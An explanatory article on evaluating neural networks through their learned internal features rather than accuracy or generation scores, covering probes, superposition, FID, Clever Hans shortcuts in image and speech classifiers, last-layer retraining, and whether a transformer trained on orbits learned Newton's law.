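# Judging a trained neural network by the features it has learned rather than by its accuracy or the quality of what it generates

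## What is a learned feature, and what do accuracy and generation quality measure?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Some networks are classifiers, which assign each input a label, such as the digit in an image of handwriting. Others are generative models, which produce text, images or other data resembling their examples. People usually judge both by their outputs, either by how many labels are right or by how good the generated text and images are.

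We can also judge a network by what it has learned to represent internally. Between input and output, a network computes many intermediate numbers. Some of these, alone or in combination, track recognisable properties of the input, such as a curve in an image or the sentiment of a sentence. Researchers call these the network's features. Feature analysis aims to find out which properties a trained network represents, especially those that separate one class of data from another, and how they affect its output. Much of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal computations.

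### Inside a small image classifier

A network is a chain of simple steps, or layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In *Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning*, Ho (2022) trained LeNet-5, a small and well-known network, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, so the input is 1,024 numbers. The first layer slides six small filters across the image. At every position, each filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results, and a squashing function then maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1. This gives six grids of 28 by 28 numbers. The network averages neighbouring values to shrink the grids, applies two more sets of filters, and produces 120 numbers, then 84, then ten scores, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score.

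Each intermediate number is an activation, the output of one unit (often called a neuron) for a given input. The activations of layer l form a vector, a⁽ˡ⁾. If **x** is the input and f⁽ˡ⁾ is the computation of layer l, then a⁽⁰⁾ = **x** and a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾). The 84 activations near the end of Ho's network can be treated as the coordinates of a point in an 84-dimensional space, the activation space of that layer. Each image is then a point in this space, and the whole collection is a cloud of points.

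Training rearranges this cloud. Ho measured how often an image's nearest neighbour at each layer was a different digit. This rate generally fell from one layer to the next, and as training went on it fell most in the final layers, as the network gradually separated the digits.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight and activation. They attribute the difficulty of understanding a network to its complexity, not to hidden information. It is much harder to work out what the 84 numbers for an image of a seven represent than to print them.

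### What the word "feature" refers to

The simplest proposal is that a feature is a single unit. Suppose a unit's activation is high whenever the word "blue" occurs and near zero otherwise, and that raising it by hand pushes the output towards blue things. Barez, Wu and colleagues would accept this as a unit for the concept of blue in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Single units are a reasonable place to look for features because in many layers the nonlinear step acts on each unit separately. Early studies of image classifiers found units that seemed to encode attributes such as redness or a vertical edge.

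Many units are less tidy. They respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common, a condition that researchers call polysemanticity. This led many of them to look for features in directions instead. A direction is a weighted mixture of units, and the strength of the feature is the projection of the activation vector onto it. With two units whose activations are 3 and 1, and a direction (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. According to the linear representation hypothesis, in its strong form, a whole activation vector is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by its strength:

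h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The φs are fixed directions, and the αs vary with the input. There may be more directions than units, which researchers call superposition. A space of 84 dimensions has room for only 84 directions at exact right angles, but for many more at nearly right angles. Superposition would explain polysemantic units, since each unit would take part in several features at once. Barez and colleagues treat both superposition and the idea that features are directions as hypotheses. They cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own, and other work in which concepts lay along curved surfaces rather than straight lines.

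"Feature" can also mean a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think much confusion comes from switching between this meaning and the others. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation (the unit or direction that encodes something) and its content (what is encoded). Some papers give the two separate names. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), for example, uses "feature" only for the pattern in the input, "feature vector" for its direction, and "feature activation" for its strength.

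Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "feature" means. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call any subspace of a suitable activation space a feature, and leave experiments to determine whether it means anything. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the activation must both predict the concept and affect the network's behaviour. Deep learning theorists, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains, speak of feature learning when a certain function built from the network's gradients changes during training. This definition is exact but gives little help in interpreting a particular network.

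The rest of the disagreement is about substance. The same activations can be decomposed in more than one way, and the data do not obviously favour one. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that its decompositions are not unique. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition and would choose among them by purpose. Some researchers doubt that features are the right unit of analysis at all. Most of the work is compatible with defining a feature as a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as one unit or one direction in activation space.

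### Linear separability and probes

Two classes are linearly separable in a layer if some direction w and some threshold b exist such that w·a is above b for every example of one class and below b for every example of the other. Such a w is called a separating direction. In two dimensions, the boundary between the classes is a straight line; in 84 dimensions, it is a flat 83-dimensional surface.

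No straight line can separate two classes if one is at the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the other is at (0, 1) and (1, 0). But a layer that computes the absolute difference of the two coordinates sends the first class to 0 and the second to 1, so any threshold between 0 and 1 separates them. The nonlinear layers of a classifier perform this kind of transformation. Ho's network computes its ten final scores as weighted sums of the 84 activations before them, so it can tell every three from every eight only if a flat boundary already separates the two digits in those activations.

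A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from a network's activations. The researcher leaves the network itself unchanged, feeds it inputs for which the property is known, records the activations of one layer, and fits

ŷ = g(Wa + b)

where W and b are the probe's own weights and g turns the result into a prediction, for instance a probability. The probe then faces inputs that played no part in the fitting. The property need not be one that the network was trained to report. A probe on a digit classifier could look for the slant of the handwriting, or the thickness of the pen.

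If the probe succeeds, the property can be decoded from that layer. Failure is harder to interpret, because the property may be absent or may be encoded in a form too complex for the probe to decode. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, gives the retina as an example. The retina's signals contain the information needed to identify an object, but a linear decoder cannot extract the object's identity until the brain has processed them further.

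### What the usual scores average over

Held-out accuracy is the share of examples a network classifies correctly in data that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Separate data are needed because the error on training data can stay the same while the error on new data rises. After 15 passes through the 60,000 training images, Ho's classifier misclassified 0.3% of them and 1.2% of the test images. When Ho trained it on only 10,000 images, the training error was again 0.3%, but the test error rose to 2.6%.

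Accuracy is an average over test examples, so it counts all mistakes equally. An error rate of 1.2% on MNIST's 10,000 test images means about 120 mistakes, and the score is the same whether the network misread twelve of each digit or 120 sevens. Ho adds that accuracy confirms that the network works as a whole but gives little insight into what its internal layers have learned.

For language models the basic score is next-token loss. A token is a word or a piece of one, and at each position the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss, which *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) sets out in detail, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that went to the token that actually came next:

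loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | the tokens before it)

A lower loss is better. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. It can be thought of as the number of equally likely options for the next token. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4.

The loss is averaged over tokens, so very different predictions can produce the same value. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 two times in a row has the same loss as one that gives it 1/2 and then 1/8. *MesaNet* (2025) reports that losses also tend to differ a good deal between early and late tokens in a sequence, so it compares models position by position.

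For image generators the standard score is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it as a way to compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. They ran the real images through Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and recorded the activations of one of its last layers, which has 2,048 units. From these vectors they computed the mean m₁ and the covariance matrix C₁, which holds the variance of each activation and the degree to which each pair varies together. They did the same with 50,000 generated images to get m₂ and C₂. The distance is

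FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows as the centres of the two clouds move apart, and the second as their spreads differ. With a single activation the formula comes down to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Heusel and colleagues found that FID rose steadily as they added noise, blur or black rectangles to images.

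FID compares only the mean and covariance of the Inception activations for each set of images. Two very different sets can have the same mean and covariance, and *MIND* (2026) describes a way to exploit this to lower the FID without visibly changing the images. FID also depends on what Inception detects. Inception was trained to recognise objects, and *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that such training makes its activations insensitive to texture and sharpness, which people notice.

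So the Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures features, but they are the features of another network. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, calculated how much each direction in Inception's activation space contributed to the FID. They compared images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of photographs. The FID was 14.6, and a single direction accounted for 24% of it. This direction ran from cluttered scenes to pictures of one subject, and the generated images lay further towards the simple end. When the generator took more steps to refine each image, a separate score of the quality of individual images improved while the FID got worse. Two-thirds of the worsening lay along that one direction, so the FID can get worse because images are simpler than COCO's, even when their individual quality scores improve.

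Each of these formulas evaluates a network only through its outputs. Accuracy depends on the labels it predicts, next-token loss on the probabilities it assigns, and FID on the images it generates and on Inception, a separate network. Two networks with identical outputs therefore receive identical scores, even if their hidden layers differ.

### Present, used, and true of the world

The claim that a network "has" a feature may mean that a property is present in the network's activations, that the network uses that property, or that the property is true of the world. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

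In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues (2021) built a tiny network that computes a value its output does not use. The network takes three single-digit numbers and outputs their sum. Of its three hidden units, one adds the first two numbers, one adds all three, and one copies the third. The output layer gives the unit that adds all three a weight of one and the other two units a weight of zero. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the activations are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit would always recover the sum of the first two numbers, but changing that unit's activation from 5 to 500 would leave the output at 9.

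Evidence that a network uses a feature therefore has to come from an intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation or an input and observes what happens to the output. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict the model's refusals, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there. To conclude that the layer affects refusal, the researcher has to alter the activations and see the refusals change, and even then the conclusion applies only to the conditions tested.

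Researchers differ on how much of this the word "representation" should imply. Baker and colleagues describe a loose notion, common in machine learning, in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, and a strict notion in which the system must also use that information. They think the two notions suit different projects and that neither is the better theory.

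A feature can be present and in use but still be wrong. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The visual system carries as much information about where things are as before, and the person acts on it, but reaches left for an object on the right. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), something counts as a representation only if it carries information, is used, and can be wrong. When a neural network misrepresents two different inputs as the same, that error can help explain a wrong label.

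Activations alone cannot show whether a feature is true of the world, because that depends on what the data describe. Freiesleben and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that analyzing a model can support valid conclusions about the phenomenon behind the data, but that without further assumptions these conclusions are about association, not cause. For example, if a network forecasts storms from barometer readings, intervening on its activations can show that the forecast depends on the reading. Weather records can show that low readings go with storms, but neither kind of evidence would show that lowering the reading by hand causes a storm.

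## Can a classifier be accurate for the wrong reasons?

Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so a classifier can score well by using an irrelevant property that accompanies the right answer throughout that source. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that people believed could do arithmetic. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) recount in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* that the horse was responding to involuntary cues in its trainer's body language, which the trainer was unaware of giving. Counting Hans's correct answers could not have revealed this, but his failure to answer when he could not see the questioner's face did.

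The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation between an input feature and the label as spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the task as people intend it. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The standard example is telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds really do appear in front of water more often, so the background predicts the label, but a duck in a field is still a waterbird. Other spurious correlations come from how people collect data, for instance if a photographer's signature appears only on the pictures of waterbirds.

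Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the shortcut. Ordinary training does not specify which features are relevant, because the network receives only images and labels and can use any feature that reduces the error. Networks often learn shortcuts instead of the relevant features because the shortcuts are simpler or less noisy. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists cases beyond photographs, including medical imaging models that depend on hospital identifiers and language models that pick up on patterns in prompts.

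### The horse classifier and the source tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as horses, cars and trains.

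To see which parts of an image each classifier relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. This method takes the classifier's score for an answer, f(x), and divides it among the d pixels so that their shares add up to the score:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Plotting the shares gives a heatmap. The high values lay on the horse and rider for the deep network, but mostly in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a small, previously unnoticed tag in that corner naming their source.

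A heatmap estimates what a classifier uses, so the researchers also altered the images. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's score for "horse" dropped markedly, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". Held-out accuracy had not revealed the problem because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags.

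The deep network also relied on a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of non-square ones, and the padding on aeroplane images was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

### A COVID-19 classifier built on a flawed representation

Both of these classifiers learned their shortcuts from labelled images. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in networks that learn without class labels. People often use such networks as foundation models, feeding their own data through them and training small classifiers on the resulting activations. When BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of this work, announced the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, it warned that a flaw in a foundation model can spread to every model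 built on it.

The main example in the 2024 preprint is PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP that its developers trained further on radiology images and their captions. CLIP is a network that learns to match images with text. Kauffmann and colleagues used PubMedCLIP to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They imitated the early pandemic, when positive scans were scarce, by merging two sources. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 negative scans from before the pandemic, and a more varied collection on GitHub supplied 342 positive and 193 negative scans. They then trained a linear classifier, in effect a probe for COVID-19, on PubMedCLIP's activations.

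The test set had 70 positive and 70 negative scans. Class-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 88.6%. The false positive rate was 14%, or about ten of the 70 negatives. The classifier got all 45 NIH negatives right, so every false positive was among the 25 negatives from GitHub, where the rate was 40%. Ten false positives are too few to estimate that rate precisely, but the GitHub scans were closer to the variety a hospital would see, and a diagnostic test with a false positive rate near 40% would be useless there.

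To find the source of the fault, the researchers used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a network represents two images as similar. It measures the similarity of images x and x′ by the dot product of their activation vectors:

y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′)

Here Φₖ(x) is the activation of unit k for image x, so two images are similar if they strongly activate the same units. BiLRP takes one unit at a time and traces its activation back to the pixels, separately for each image. At every layer on the way, it splits a unit's share among the units feeding into it, in proportion to what each contributed. It then multiplies each pixel's share in the first image by each pixel's share in the second, and adds up the resulting tables of products over all units:

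BiLRP(y) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

The symbol ⊗ stands for the table of all pairwise products. Because a table of pixel pairs is very large, the researchers summed its entries over pairs of patches, dropped the pairs with sums near zero, and drew the rest as lines connecting the two images.

Suppose a unit's activation for one scan is 4, with 3 from a printed label and 1 from the lungs. Its activation for another scan is 5, with 4 from the label and 1 from the lungs. The unit adds 4 × 5 = 20 to the similarity. The labels account for 3 × 4 = 12 of this and the lungs for 1 × 1 = 1. The remaining 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7 comes from pairing the label in one scan with the lungs in the other.

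In real pairs of positive scans, the lines ran between text-like annotations that appeared in both images. PubMedCLIP was right to represent the scans as similar, since both patients had COVID-19, but the similarity came from the printed text. The classifier inherited this fault because its score can be rewritten as a weighted sum of similarities to the training scans xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(x)·Φ(xᵢ) + θ

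Applying LRP to the classifier helped explain which scans it got wrong. The classifier also used annotations, especially those in the upper right corner, as evidence against COVID-19. Most of the negative training scans came from NIH and had fairly uniform markings. The GitHub negatives had different markings, so they lacked this evidence and were often classified as positive.

### Trucks, fish and factory defects

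The X-ray explanation rests largely on heatmaps, but Kauffmann and colleagues tested other heatmaps by altering the images. They trained linear classifiers on several foundation models to distinguish eight kinds of truck in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CLIP did best, with 85.0% accuracy. BiLRP showed that CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a text logo in the corner. When the researchers inserted a logo into every test image, so that it no longer helped to identify the type of truck, CLIP's accuracy fell to 80.5%. A comparison network trained on labels fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%, so it was more accurate than CLIP on images with logos, the reverse of their original ranking.

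In an early layer of CLIP, they then removed the grids of activations that responded most to text. Accuracy rose to 85.0% on the images with logos and was 85.2% on the original images. This is much stronger evidence that text features had caused the drop than a heatmap would be.

On pictures of 16 kinds of fish, the foundation models responded mainly to the people holding the fish. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are networks that learn by matching different crops of the same photograph. When the researchers tested them only on pictures with people and rebalanced the classes, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. The comparison network's accuracy also fell, from 86.2% to 84.2%, so these pictures may be a little harder to classify. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the reliance on people to the training method. A person in the centre of a photograph appears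 in most crops of it, so the networks can match the crops without representing the fish.

A third case concerned factory inspection, where a system scores how unusual a product looks and flags it as defective above some threshold. One simple system, D2Neighbors, compares the pixels of each new image with those of defect-free examples. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.92 on five product categories. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are defective with the share of defects caught, and 1 is perfect.) LRP showed that part of D2Neighbors' anomaly scores came from fine, high-frequency detail in the background, unrelated to defects.

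The researchers then switched to a better method of shrinking the images, one that smooths out such detail. F1 fell to 0.80, and the share of defects that the system missed rose from 4% to 26%, because the smoothing lowered all the anomaly scores. The F1 of PatchCore, a more sophisticated system that uses a neural network's activations, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the images before they entered the system largely removed the problem. With blurring and the new resizing, F1 was 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore.

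### Diagnosing dementia from silence

Sound recordings can contain shortcuts that are harder to notice than a logo. Liu and colleagues studied the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection in which people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy volunteers describe a picture. They fine-tuned the speech network wav2vec 2.0 to tell the two groups apart and got 97.2% accuracy. They then cut out all the speech, joined the silent segments, and trained the network on those alone, which gave 98.9% accuracy.

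The silences differed in background noise and other traces of the recording conditions. After the researchers reduced the noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on silence and to 82% on the full recordings. The same processing barely changed accuracy on a Mandarin dataset, from 81% to 80.7%, so it had probably not destroyed the useful information in the speech.

High accuracy on silence proves that the recordings contain a shortcut, but not that a network trained on speech uses it. In another experiment, a network trained only on the participants' speech still identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time when tested on the interviewers' speech from the same sessions, compared with 64.1% in the Mandarin data. An interviewer's voice should reveal little about someone else's dementia, so the network must have learned something else, most likely the recording conditions.

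Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for similar problems in five other clinical speech datasets. They trained classifiers on full recordings and on silence alone, with and without noise reduction. The table gives the F1 scores of the classifiers that used wav2vec 2.0's activations, averaged over the classes with each class weighted by its size.

| Dataset | What the classifier distinguishes | Full recording | Silence | Silence after noise reduction |
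|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired articulation) or none | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression or none | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease or none | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease or none | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The results vary a good deal between datasets. TORGO most resembles the Pitt corpus, but it has only 15 speakers, so a test set contains about three. UCLASS includes only people who stutter, so its scores show that silence reveals the recording site but can't show whether it reveals a diagnosis. In DAIC-WOZ, about three-quarters of the participants were not depressed, and a classifier that always predicted "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The equal scores for silence and full recordings may mean that the classifiers learned little from either. For both Parkinson's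 datasets, classifiers did clearly better with the full recordings than with silence. Jouaiti and Ma say that their study does not identify the cues or show that all of the performance comes from them.

### When accuracy understates what a network has learned

Poor accuracy can also mislead us about what a network has learned. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied the Waterbirds dataset, in which 95% of the training images show a bird against its usual background. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background. An ordinary network had an average accuracy of 98.1%, with each combination weighted by its share of the training data, but only 74.9% on the worst combination. The lower figure could wrongly suggest that the network had never properly learned to recognise the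 birds.

To check, the researchers trained another network on images in which bird and background always matched. Its worst-group accuracy on the normal test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, almost the same as for a network trained only on birds against grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

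To fix this, they retrained only that layer. They discarded its weights and fitted a new linear classifier to the activations, using a small dataset in which every group was equally common. This is the same as fitting a probe, except that the probe becomes the network's output layer. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. They also tested CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the task was to identify blond hair and only 1% of the images showed blond men. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four percentage points in both cases, because the background and the person's gender had helped the network classify the common groups.

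In one set of experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues joined an easy image, a handwritten digit, to a harder one that determined the label. They could usually recover the harder feature from the network's activations, even when the network had relied entirely on the digit and got 0% accuracy on its worst group. They failed only when the digit always matched the label and the harder image was a colour photograph of a car or truck.

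*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) later narrowed the claim by varying the balance of groups in both the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original data, and the result was close to that of training a whole network on equally balanced data. The improvement therefore comes mainly from the data rather than from any special property of retraining. This does not undermine the finding about features, because a new linear layer can only use what the earlier layers already represent.

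Some of what these classifiers represent may also come from earlier training. Kirichenko and colleagues began the Waterbirds experiment with a network already trained on ImageNet. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained a smaller network from random weights, and retraining raised its accuracy on the rare groups only from 67.4% to 73.3%.

Retraining the last layer does not necessarily remove the shortcut either. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests this method on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant cases did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%. Some of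 the units used by the retrained layer responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise, though Le and colleagues caution that their activation maps may be inaccurate.

Chew and Wang measured this kind of mixing using images made of a relevant half and a shortcut half. They replaced one half at a time and recorded how much the network's output changed. The relevant half accounted for 70% of the total effect in the original network and 82% after retraining. They traced the problem to a step that averages activations over the whole image, which merges features from different places. When they replaced that step with a trainable weighting of locations, the relevant half's share rose to 95%.

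Attempts to remove a shortcut from a network's activations can make a classifier much less accurate on some groups. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) describes tests on UrbanCars, a dataset in which backgrounds and nearby objects act as shortcuts. A linear classifier on a pretrained network's unaltered activations had a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%. Three methods that used language models to specify the shortcuts and then removed them from the activations lowered it to between 3% and 11%.

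### Would accuracy per subgroup have been enough?

Separating the X-ray test results by source exposes the fault without heatmaps, and this is how Kauffmann and colleagues obtained the 40% false positive rate. They point out that someone who did not know about the two sources, or did not think to separate them, would have seen only the 88.6%. BiLRP required no information about where the scans came from. Group labels are often expensive, noisy, missing or unknown, according to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026). For example, nobody could have reported accuracy separately for horse pictures with and without source tags until somebody noticed the tags.

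Heatmaps have a similar weakness, because a person has to recognise that something in them is irrelevant. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes but missed the aeroplane padding until a program had grouped the heatmaps into clusters. Heatmaps also don't provide error rates. Once someone suspects a shortcut, testing the classifier's outputs, for example by pasting the tag onto a car, is often the simplest check.

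Researchers can combine the two kinds of evidence, using feature analysis to find the groups and accuracy to measure the harm. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect toxic online comments. Its method found ten candidate shortcuts in the text, which were used to define the groups for last-layer retraining. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59% to 71% for the language model BERT and from 56% to 72% for a related model, RoBERTa.

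## Can a model predict accurately without having learned the law behind the data?

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also covers moons, comets and falling stones. Both accounts predict a planet's position well, so we can't tell from accurate predictions alone which one a predictor relies on.

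The same doubt applies to neural networks that predict sequences. A network may have a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules that generate the data, or it may only have a method that works for data of that kind. Such a method can use a real pattern, such as the elliptical orbits Kepler described, rather than an accident of how someone collected the data, such as a source tag in a photograph.

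Even a perfect learner sometimes cannot identify the law from the data. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) shows this with an object that circles a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1, so that its acceleration towards the centre is 1. A pull that weakens with distance like gravity, a = 1/r², would produce this motion, and so would a pull that grows with distance like a spring's, a = r. Both laws put the object in the same place at every moment, so even an endless, noiseless recording could not distinguish them.

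Releasing the object at rest from distance 2 could distinguish the two laws, because it would start inward with an acceleration of 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. Yuan and Liu calculate that, with noisy measurements, the chance of choosing the wrong law falls from about 25% after one release to 0.3% after 16. Repeating the circular orbit leaves that chance at 50%. They also prove, under certain continuity assumptions, that a learner can recover the law to any desired accuracy if and only if, for every pair of different candidate laws, some permitted experiment tells them apart.

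### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on a much richer set of orbits, from ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had a star and one to ten planets on ellipses of varied size and elongation. A spring-like pull would put the star at the centre of each ellipse instead of at a focus, so these data do distinguish the two laws.

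The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million weights. To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, each about 1.4% of the distance from the Earth to the sun. The network learned to predict the next positions, either a week or six months later, from the positions so far. The training data contained 20 billion tokens.

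On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect. Part of this score is easy to get because a planet doesn't move far in one step. A rule that always predicts the previous position has 99.8% less squared error than one that always predicts the orbit's average position. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the previous-position rule's. When predicting 100 steps ahead, the transformer's error was about a thousandth of that rule's.

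To find out whether the network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training on a new task. The task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network with a Newtonian world model should need only a few examples. The researchers began with our solar system and supplied the correct force for 1% of the positions, but the network predicted the rest poorly.

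They next fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They drew five random samples of its predictions, which they call galaxies, and ran symbolic regression on each. This technique searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different one every time:

| Sample | Formula fitted to the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
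| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law. As a check, the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the method's predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The evidence doesn't fully support this, since all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set. Three of the formulas don't contain the distance, and their values vary by less than a factor of two, although the planets' masses ranged over a factor of 10,000. The search probably found no regular relation and fitted noise. That would still mean the network failed to apply Newton's law, but it wouldn't show that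 the network had five different laws.

The nearest-neighbour method also had the advantage of receiving the planet's mass, m₁, directly, while the network had to infer it from two force values that the researchers supplied for each test system. The force depends on m₁, but the orbits contain almost no information about it, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star. The network still did badly in the solar-system test, which is fairer in this respect. There the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem.

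A network may have learned a law even if it fails to apply it. In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the values at the other positions were poor, though all three can state Newton's law on request.

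### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on a planet's state, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from limited data in some ways rather than others. If a network organises its inputs by their underlying state, then after learning a label for one input it should extend that label to other inputs in the same state. The probe tests whether it does, without reading the network's activations.

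The procedure starts from a proposed world model, which assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. The researchers flip a coin for each state to give it a label of 0 or 1, pick 100 inputs, and fine-tune a copy of the network on their labels. They record the copy's predictions for other inputs. Then they repeat all this with new coin flips, 100 times in total, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs. Two scores summarise the result, one for respecting state (R-IB) and one for distinguishing it (D-IB):

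R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(X) = m_D(X′)) | φ(X) = φ(X′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(X) = m_D(X′)) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) ]

Here m_D(X) is the prediction for input X from the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over datasets and pairs. R-IB is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if inputs in different states get different ones. Both must be high, because a network that always predicted 0 would have a perfect R-IB.

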